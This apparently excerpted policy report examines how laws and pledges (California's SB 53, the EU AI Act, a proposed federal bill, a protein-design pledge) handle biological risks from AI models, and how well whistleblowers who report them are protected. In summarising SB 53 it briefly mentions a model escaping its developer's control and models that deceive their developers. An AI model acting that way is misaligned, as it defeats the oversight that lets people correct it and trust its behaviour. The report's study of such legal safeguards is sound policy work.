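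These statements mostly describe what went into a model, while a system card mainly describes what the finished model can do. Leaving data out of training does not always keep a capability out of a model, as the later retraining of Evo 2 showed. Evo 2's developers also reported that the finished model performed poorly on the viruses excluded from its training data. That is a capability result, but it applies only to the model as Arc released it.

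Neither group has anything like the CB-2 threshold, a level of danger named in advance at which it would hold a model back, and neither publishes a new risk assessment every few months. A university laboratory may not have the resources to do so. Anthropic sells access to its models and has a large staff to test them, while a laboratory may have only two postdocs and a grant that is about to end.

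The nearest thing developers of biological AI have to a common policy is Responsible Biodesign's pledge, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*. It is dated 8 March 2024 and came out of discussions at an AI safety meeting that the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held in October 2023. The signatories promise to use AI for society's benefit and "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm", as quoted in UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. They start from the belief that the benefits of AI for protein design far outweigh the harms.

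Rosetta Commons' pledge, *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), had 154 signatures within about a week. More than 170 people eventually signed, including David Baker, who won a 2024 Nobel Prize for designing proteins with computers. GeekWire noted that researchers at Google DeepMind were not among the early signatories, though Google has its own AI principles.

Signatories formally commit to standards that the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes as "creating obligations to report concerning research practices". Signatories must also buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders.

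But "research practices" describes Ines's situation less well than it describes a colleague ordering suspicious DNA or ignoring safety rules. In her case, everyone has behaved properly and the model has turned out more dangerous than they expected. A signatory could still read the phrase broadly and report the model, but if she would rather publish, she could read it narrowly without breaking any law, because the pledge is voluntary.

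Funders could give the pledge more force. The recommended actions from the *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, held in January 2025, build on these commitments and address funders and policymakers as well as scientists. A funder can make a safety report a condition of the next grant, which would matter far more to most laboratories than signing a pledge online.

### California's law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the first American state law written specifically for the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Newsom had convened a group of experts after the veto, and the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* traces the law to their recommendations for transparency,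 incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They may leave out details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe in general terms what they left out and why.

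The law defines catastrophic risk more concretely than most companies do. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

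Fifty casualties is a far lower threshold than "worse than COVID-19". Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its own sense in the February Risk Report and explains in a footnote that it addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. Readers therefore can't tell from the Risk Report alone whether the company has met its legal duty.

The definition also excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form outside an AI model. This exclusion resembles the baseline in the uplift trials and leaves the same dispute unresolved, since a developer could claim that every fact in a dangerous answer was already public.

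SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

These deadlines probably wouldn't apply to Ines's discovery. They cover critical safety incidents, such as harm that a catastrophic risk has already caused, or the theft of a model's weights that results in injuries. One category covers a danger before anyone is hurt, but it concerns models that deceive their developers. A test showing that a model could help someone make a weapon is evidence of risk, but it isn't a critical safety incident, so it doesn't trigger the 15-day deadline.

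Her finding would have to become public another way. If the company tested for biological risk under its framework, the release report must summarise the results. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that left out a confirmed result and called its model safe could be breaking it. The company could much more easily leave out an unconfirmed session with one virologist and still be honest. The law protects certain employees who report such dangers, but it mostly lets the developer judge what counts as a finding.

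Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. This matters for biology because a company may work with a model for months, with its filters off, before selling it. The California Legislature also told the office to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, and it exempted certain reports from the state's public records law. Confidential reporting lets officials see evidence that would be dangerous to publish, but nobody else can tell whether they acted on it.

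### The biological models that SB 53 misses

California's threshold of 10^26 operations makes sense for chatbots, where more computing has usually meant a more capable model. Biological models are much smaller. ESM3's developers report training it with just over 10^24 operations, which they believed at the time was the most ever used for a biological model.

Training the largest version of Evo 2 took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data. This version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) operations.

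| Model or legal threshold | Training operations |
|---|---|
| White House order of 2023, for biological-sequence models | 10^23 |
| ESM3 | just over 10^24 |
| Evo 2, largest version | about 2.2 × 10^24 |
| European Union, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 |

ESM3 falls short of California's computing threshold by a factor of nearly 100, and Evo 2 by a factor of about 45. Computing would have to double five or six times from Evo 2's level before a biological model reached the threshold. That may take a while, because Villalobos and Atanasov found that the growth of biological models slowed markedly after 2021. Specialised models such as AlphaFold use even less computing. Epoch AI estimates that the largest of them use about a tenth as much as the largest protein language models, which puts them at roughly a thousandth of the threshold.

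Legislators could lower SB 53's computing threshold, but that alone wouldn't be enough to cover biological models. The law covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, and a developer could reasonably argue that a model which analyzes and generates DNA sequences is neither. The revenue test would also exempt nearly every university and non-profit from the heaviest duties. But a company that adapted a frontier chatbot for biology would probably still be covered, because the computing used to train the original model counts toward the threshold.

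President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government about their security and safety testing if they used more than 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. Training ESM3 took about ten times that many. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Arc released Evo 2.

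The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude measure of its biological danger. A small model trained on hazardous data could be more dangerous than a large one trained on harmless proteins. A better rule for biological models would probably combine a low computing threshold with questions about the model's training data and what it can predict. Epoch AI classes predicting pathogens' properties, such as how easily a virus spreads, as a small part of the field but especially relevant to biosecurity. A disclosure duty limited to models that make such predictions would exempt most laboratories.

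### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and requires more. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, one large enough to affect the whole European market or society. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

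A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one of four risks that developers must always assess, and asks developers to send the AI Office a detailed report on each model. Officials can therefore read about biological tests that companies haven't made public.

Biological models mostly fall outside this law too, partly because of what they produce. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. ESM3 and Evo 2 are well above the computing threshold, but they produce proteins and DNA.

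Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that New York was still considering its own bill, the RAISE Act, when Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference for insiders is that developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois legislators have also taken up duties for frontier developers in SB 315.

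A company that operates nationwide will tend to follow the strictest deadline for reporting incidents, so New York's 72 hours could become the national standard in practice. If more states pass similar laws but copy California's definition of a frontier model, those laws would do little to regulate a university's protein model.

### Does a duty to report discourage testing?

A developer can report only what it knows. If finding a dangerous capability brings publicity, expensive safeguards and questions from officials, the easiest way to avoid all three is not to test for it. Critics of disclosure rules fear that such rules put the companies that test most thoroughly at a disadvantage to those that don't test at all.

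An invented example shows how strong the incentive to skip testing could be. Suppose a biological test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a danger that would cost the company $200 million in delays and safeguards. On average, testing costs $2 million plus 10% of $200 million, or $22 million. Skipping the test costs nothing if the law requires companies to report results but not to test.

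Anthropic's complaint about its old pledge to pause is some evidence that companies respond to such pressures. The complaint was about declaring a danger, which is only one step after testing for it. But the example leaves out other incentives. A company that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits and lose customers, and its staff don't want to help kill people. Anthropic and its main rivals were testing for biological risks before any law required it. The objection is stronger for small developers with little to lose, and for a company under pressure to release a model next week.

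The obvious remedy is to require developers to run tests as well as report the results. Drug companies can't avoid bad results by skipping trials, because they can't sell a drug without them. The European law already works somewhat like this for the largest general-purpose models. California's law is weaker because it requires large developers to describe how they will look for catastrophic risks and then do what they described, but lets them commit to very little testing.

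In the example, if officials caught half of the companies that skipped the test, the fine would have to exceed $44 million to make skipping unprofitable. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Officials who can delay a release don't need to rely on fines, because a delay costs a company much more.

A company with a duty to test could also run weak tests, by choosing questions its model is sure to fail or stopping before the results become awkward. That is why thezvi's question about the missing number is important. A developer would find it harder to explain away a bad result if it had to state before testing which result would count as dangerous, and an outside body had to agree. A rule could also make developers list the dangers they did not test for, so that customers and officials could see the gaps and draw their own conclusions.

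Requiring developers to test biological models for dangerous capabilities creates a risk that mostly doesn't arise with chatbots. The most direct way to find out whether a model can design something dangerous is to have it try, and if it succeeds, the tester is left with a dangerous design. A small laboratory would be a bad place to store it. Legislators who want these models tested should start with the few that look most dangerous and pay a secure outside team to do the testing, so that a developer could learn that its model had failed without ever holding the design.

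## What protects a person who reports a biological risk?

Outside testers need legal protection at least as much as a developer's own staff, because a company that dislikes their findings can hire someone else next time. California law, which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there, gives outside testers very little protection. It protects employees better, but how much better depends on their jobs and on whether the danger they found involves a violation of the law.

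A whistleblower law has four main parts: the people it covers, the things they may report, the people they may report to, and the consequences for an employer that retaliates, for example by firing them. A gap in any of these can leave a worker unprotected. For example, someone who reports a real danger to a newspaper may lose the protection she would have had if she had reported it to the state's attorney general.

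### Whom California protects

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. It long predates SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier AI developers, but it covers more in AI now because SB 53 gave those developers new legal duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, lists several violations that any employee can now report, including misleading the public about catastrophic risks and failing to follow a published safety framework. An accountant who learned that her company had used a false safety claim to hide a confirmed biological test result could report it, as could the scientist who ran the test.

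Many dangers break no law, and SB 53 protects people who report those dangers only if they are "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Nobody knows yet how many people that includes. LawAI explains that a court reading the definition broadly could include everyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, while a court reading it narrowly could include only part of the safety team. A virologist on the safety team is almost certainly covered. It is much less clear whether the law covers a scientist whose job is to make the model better at biology, even though she might notice a danger before the virologist.

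Neither the old law nor the new one covers contractors, although developers often use them to test for dangerous capabilities. Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit newspaper. Legislators narrowed the definition of who was protected in the first week of September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Governor Newsom's expert panel had recommended protecting contractors and third parties. When the newspaper asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to explain the late changes, he said he couldn't recall the details.

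The March 2025 version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analyses, protected employees in general but set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final law improved on this by lowering the threshold to more than 50, but far fewer people can use it.

Employees can also have trouble finding out whether their employer is a frontier developer covered by SB 53, because that depends on how much computing power the company used to train its models, which companies often keep secret. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. Anthropic evidently considers itself one too, since it publishes documents to comply with the law.

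### What they can report, and to whom

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if it comes from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The law's section on reporting, which FindLaw reproduces in full, requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so nobody has to wait until people fall ill. The San Francisco Public Press reported that in most cases someone must already have been harmed before an employee gets protection, but this looks like a misreading. The law's list of past harms defines critical safety incidents, so it helps determine which employees are covered.

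The casualty threshold has attracted a lot of criticism. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, while New York's general whistleblower law covers a serious danger to even one person. The threshold probably matters less in biology than elsewhere, since a weapon that could start an outbreak would easily pass 50. An employee would find it harder to show that the model makes a material difference than to meet the threshold, because so much biology is already available online.

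Under California's SB 53, a covered employee can take her report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, and "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. Companies must send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 doesn't protect a covered employee who reports a danger there if the danger breaks no law.

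Covered employees can use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an existing law requires officials to keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during their initial review. Confidentiality after that review is less certain. LawAI criticises the outside channels for having no confidentiality rules, which is too harsh on the hotline.

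Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any director accused in a report. But the law doesn't explicitly bar a company from trying to work out who sent a report. If only five people saw a biological test result, the company can narrow the source of an anonymous report about it to those five.

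A covered employee may use the internal channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause" to believe it. LawAI points out that somebody with an honest suspicion but little evidence could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes her. Early suspicions often have little evidence behind them, but they give a company the most time to check.

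### When an employer retaliates

An employee who believes her company punished her for reporting can sue. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps employees a good deal, because a company can nearly always find something wrong with somebody's work.

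*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a dispute that shows the need for such a rule. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders have no good way of knowing who is right, and she would face a very difficult case if she had to prove the company's motives on her own.

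A judge can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and that order stays in force during an appeal. Before granting a temporary order, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An employee who wins may recover her legal fees.

If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of her report, California law also presumes that the employer was retaliating unless it can show otherwise. This rule comes from a 2023 law, SB 497, which amended section 1102.5 (LegiScan, *CA SB497*, 2023). *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to good legislation, recommends that other places copy the presumption. SB 53's section on catastrophic risk doesn't contain it, so an employee who reports a violation of the law may have an easier time in court than one who reports a lawful danger, even if the danger is worse.

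The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. The fine goes to the employee, according to Ganz and Koch, but it is too small to deter companies of this size. A lawsuit might deter them, since damages can be much larger.

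How much an employee could lose by reporting depends partly on her shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000. SB 53 doesn't address companies that take back an employee's shares, as the San Francisco Public Press points out. Earlier court decisions make it likely that a dismissed employee could recover what she lost, but that is not very comforting to someone deciding whether to risk most of her savings. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticizes the law for lacking a proper deadline for claims and a proper set of remedies. That is a fair description of SB 53, although the Labor Code fills some of the gaps.

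Even perfect protection from retaliation wouldn't ensure that anyone acted on the report. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a dangerous model is legal, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its plans.

### Washington and Brussels

Congress has been considering a broader law, and the European Union already has one that covers more people.

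| | California's SB 53 and Labor Code | Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive, as it applies to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Not passed | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| People | Employees only; for dangers that break no law, only those with safety duties | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others |
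| Subject | Violations of law and catastrophic risks | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, and substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of the Act |
| Recipients | Managers, the attorney general, federal authorities | Managers and government officials | Employers and authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| After retaliation | Lawsuit, court order, fine of up to $10,000 | Legal claim against the employer | Remedies and penalties set by each country |

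Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. That phrase comes from a law that has protected federal employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts haven't read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe. An insider who feared that a model could help someone poison 20 people could seek protection under the bill, but probably not under SB 53.

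The bill would also prevent employees from signing these rights away. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that even though courts might already refuse to enforce a gagging clause against a genuine whistleblower, the clause can still keep people quiet, because few want to test it in court against a company with far more money.

Sources disagree about which federal proposal would cover contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says that Grassley's bill covers them. Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage to a nearly identical amendment to the annual defense bill, which Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026. Either way, contractors would have far better protection than California gives them.

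None of this is law yet. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can stop, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 on starting debate on the defense bill, which was not enough to proceed. In November members of Congress were still pressing for additions to it.

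Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with a 56 to 44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may not hurt a bill with support from both parties, but Grassley will no longer chair the committee that handles it.

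Congress could also weaken California's protections. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* described a House draft in June that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies develop models. The draft has since been split up. One of the resulting bills, the FRONTIER Act, would bring frontier safety laws like SB 53 under federal control, a sponsor's office said in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bill would leave generally applicable state laws alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), so section 1102.5 should survive. But if SB 53's reporting duties disappeared, employees would have fewer violations to report under section 1102.5. One of the sponsors now proposes letting stronger state rules stand.

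The EU's Whistleblower Directive dates from 2019 and works through the laws of member countries. The AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act, and under the Act's timetable that protection began on 2 August 2026. The Directive protects contractors, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of a report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 leaves relatives out, noting that couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

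The AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and keep exchanging messages with officials. Ganz and Koch, who both advised on the tool, say it was the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. For about eight months, people who used it couldn't count on the Directive to protect them.

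The Directive is narrower than the American proposal in one respect, because it protects reports of breaches but not reports of dangers that break no rule. This makes little difference for the largest general-purpose models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and a company that ignored a confirmed biological danger would probably be breaking the Act. An American employee could also send a report to the AI Office, but the Directive works through the employment laws of European countries, so she would struggle to use it against an employer in San Francisco.

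### What companies promise

A company can offer more protection than the law requires. Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement terms against public warnings about safety is useful because SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public statements. But a dismissed employee could rely more easily on a statute than on a policy that the company wrote and can revise.

OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline when its exit agreements became a scandal in 2024, and it has since published its policy on raising concerns. But Bullock and Arnold observe that OpenAI's retreat from the agreements did not change the law, so another company could still have used the same terms. SB 53 has since partly closed that gap by forbidding contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports.

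Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. This would let a scientist compare employers before accepting a job. Who runs the reporting channel is especially important, because in-house lawyers have a duty to the company, as LawAI notes, and an executive may be the subject of the complaint. Ganz and Koch think the board should be in charge of the channel.

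### Three people, three results

Suppose Ruth works in San Francisco, on the safety team at the company that hired Ines. She tests the model on novices and confirms what Ines found. Her managers decide to release the model anyway, and the draft release report calls it safe.

Ruth is in a strong position. Assessing biological risk is her job, so she should count as a covered employee. The test results give her reasonable cause to believe the danger is real, and she can report it to the attorney general. If the company publishes the report as drafted, she can probably also report a misleading statement, which would give her the 90-day presumption if the company punishes her.

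Ruth's main problem is that the release is a month away, but the company has to show internal reports to its directors only once a quarter. If she files a report through the official channel the day after a quarterly update, the board might not see it until two months after the release. She could go straight to the attorney general, but that office doesn't have to respond before the release either.

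The company might also argue that Ruth wasn't blowing the whistle when she told her manager about the results, because she was only doing her job. Ganz and Koch warn that employers use this argument against safety researchers. Section 1102.5 explicitly protects employees who report violations as part of their job, but SB 53's own section has no such provision. Ruth would lose all protection if she took the story to a newspaper. If she holds a work visa, she could also lose her right to stay in the country before a court decided her case, unless a judge quickly ordered the company to keep her on.

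Ines has seen the same danger, but she is a contractor hired for a month of testing, so neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers her. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long period might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but a month is not long. If a testing firm employs Ines, section 1102.5 might protect her from the firm. But the developer could still drop the firm as a supplier, so the firm has a reason to keep her quiet.

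In California, Ines's best option is to tell Ruth everything she knows and let Ruth make the report, which works only if Ruth agrees with her. Ines would be better protected under the federal bill, in Europe, or even under New York's general whistleblower law, because all three cover contractors.

Owen is a postdoctoral researcher at a university. His group has trained a protein model, and he finds that it can predict the properties of dangerous viruses much better than anyone expected. His supervisor wants to publish the weights next week.

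SB 53 doesn't protect Owen, because his laboratory isn't a frontier developer. Section 1102.5 covers him as an employee, but he has no violation to report, because no law forbids his funder or supervisor from sharing such a model. The Responsible Biodesign pledge may oblige him to report a concern, but it can't protect him afterwards. Moving to Europe wouldn't help much either, because the AI Act mostly doesn't cover biological models.

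However, other laws may protect Owen. If he works for the University of California, a law for public employees covers reports of conditions that could significantly threaten the public's health or safety. If a federal grant pays for his work, another law protects employees of grant recipients who report a substantial and specific danger to certain officials, including the funding agency's inspector general. Neither law requires a risk of 50 casualties, so in that respect Owen could be better protected than Ruth. He would still need to show that his report fits the law he relies on, and a student who isn't an employee might have no such protection.

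### Trade secrets and false alarms

Companies worry that a broad whistleblower law would help people steal their trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people have protection, more of them will use it unfairly. He wanted the law to respect the companies' concern. The concern is reasonable, because a tester's report on a biological danger could easily reveal how a company trains its models or where its filters fail.

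But the risk of a leak depends mainly on who receives the report. A contractor who has tested a model already knows its secrets, and a law can let her tell the attorney general without letting her tell a competitor. Bullock and Arnold defend the federal bill on these grounds, because it protects only reports inside the company and to appropriate officials. They accept that this leaves people who go to journalists or watchdog groups unprotected. That drawback is smaller than usual in biology, because the details a company wants to keep secret are often the ones an attacker would want, and they shouldn't be published.

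Protecting trade secrets is therefore a good reason to limit who receives reports, but a poor reason to exclude contractors. The hotline's guarantee covers only the initial review, so legislators who want more assurance could require officials to keep these reports confidential for as long as the information remains dangerous.

False alarms are harder to deal with. Ruth's colleagues could sincerely disagree about whether a result with a few dozen novices means anything, and a company could face investigations over models that turn out to be harmless. The usual answer is the "reasonable cause" standard, which Ganz and Koch explain is based on what a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed in the same position. It protects somebody who makes an honest mistake, but not somebody who invents a danger to get back at her manager.

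SB 53 requires a whistleblower to have a reasonable belief, not proof. This answers some critics, including Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, who told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a model would cause. But an insider still has to guess whether a judge will later find her belief reasonable. Because the uplift trials have produced mixed evidence, some people with good reasons to worry will decide not to report.

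False alarms do relatively little harm under the current rules. A report to the attorney general doesn't stop a release, so a mistaken one mostly takes up some of the company lawyers' time and perhaps leads to an awkward meeting. If officials gain the power to delay models, as they probably should, mistakes will do more harm and somebody will have to sort the reports quickly. Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives such reports to have technical experts available. For biological risks, that means people who can read Ruth's results and tell within days whether the novices were doing something that matters.

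## How often does whistleblowing work, and at what cost?

Ruth could win a lawsuit against her employer and still fail to stop the release. Before she reports anything, she will probably want to know how often people in her position succeed and what harm they suffer. Researchers have a rough idea of the harm, but they know much less about how often reports succeed, because failed reports rarely become public.

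### Thirty whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowers to work out how a government office for AI whistleblowers should operate. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent roughly 90 minutes to three hours researching each case in interviews, newspapers and academic work, and recorded what they found in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the report.

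Where the sources didn't settle a point, Beri and Baker gave a range. For example, 17 of the 30 people definitely suffered retaliation and three more may have, which gives 57% to 67%.

| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
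| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to have a moral motive. People like to describe their own motives as noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at colleagues who had the same information and kept quiet. Moral motives were usually mixed with others. At least a third of the whistleblowers also held a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive. A company that discovers a grudge behind a report therefore hasn't learned much about whether the report is true.

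Only four of the 30 people (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Half made their first report outside the organisation. By their last report, more than 80% had gone outside, so at least ten people reported to their employer first and went outside later.

Ruth can't work out her chances from these figures, because the lists include only cases in which the whistleblower had some success. If ten people succeed, the list has ten names on it whether 20 people reported a danger or 1,000 did.

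The cases are also famous, which probably explains much of the low figure for anonymity, since a named person makes a better news story. The effect of fame on the retaliation figure is harder to judge. Journalists like to write about people who suffered for telling the truth, which would raise the figure. But if a company quietly forces someone out before anyone hears her story, her case never makes the list, which would lower it.

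The sample is also small. Even if it were representative, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

Some of the results match research on less famous people. A 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues, which Beri and Baker cite, found that 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers were motivated mainly by integrity, justice and altruism, even though all had filed lawsuits that could have made them rich. Half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. It seems safe to tell Ruth that retaliation is common and that she should expect a miserable time, but not to give her a percentage.

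### Years against weeks

In most of the 30 cases, the wrongdoing was still ongoing when the whistleblower reported it. Beri and Baker found an end date for 19 of these, in which the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years. Two cases that lasted 26 and 38 years raised the mean to about seven years.

The three years run from the start of the wrongdoing to its end, including the time before anybody noticed it, so they don't measure how long a report takes to work. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem.

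Taking a year to decide whether to report is quick for a fraud that has been going on since the last decade, but too slow for a model that comes out next month. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and its next major model seven weeks apart. A company that kept up this pace would release about 22 models in three years. If Ruth took a year to decide whether to report a model, most customers would have stopped using it by then.

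Doubt causes some of the delay. In at least 40% of the 30 cases, the whistleblower didn't trust anybody to act on the report, and fear of retaliation was about as common. Beri and Baker want an AI whistleblower office to include advisers who can tell people whether they have reasonable cause to report. That would help Ruth more than most of their proposals, because she has only four weeks and could spend one of them looking for a lawyer.

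### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Fraud is the best-studied kind of corporate wrongdoing, and insiders play a large part in exposing it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to find out who first exposed the fraud.

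Employees exposed the fraud in 17% of cases, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 7%). The news media and regulators from outside finance each accounted for 13%. Dyck and colleagues think employees do well because they come across the evidence in their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it. Ines and Ruth also came across their evidence this way, without setting out to investigate anybody.

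The person the public remembers as the whistleblower may not be the one who brought the scandal to light. For the energy company Enron, Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press made famous. This is another reason to be careful with lists of well-known cases.

A later paper, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate is based on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients. If employees expose 17% of that third, they expose roughly 6% of all frauds. This calculation is crude, because the paper and the earlier one cover different samples. It also gives the share of frauds that employees expose, not the share of employees' reports that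 work. But it suggests that outsiders shouldn't be much reassured when nobody has blown the whistle on a company.

Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed after speaking up. This is higher than Beri and Baker's figure for retaliation, but it comes from an even smaller group, since the researchers had only 27 employee cases to study in detail.

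### Do rewards help?

Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. These rewards are mostly available in industries that sell a lot to the government, above all health care. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries.

Health care might differ in other ways. Dyck and colleagues checked whether heavy regulation or flatter management could explain the gap, but it remained. They also found a smaller share of frivolous shareholder suits in health care than elsewhere, which is some evidence against the fear that rewards attract false accusations. They found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect, though their data stop in 2004, so the law had little time to work. Still, protection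 from punishment may not be enough to get people to come forward.

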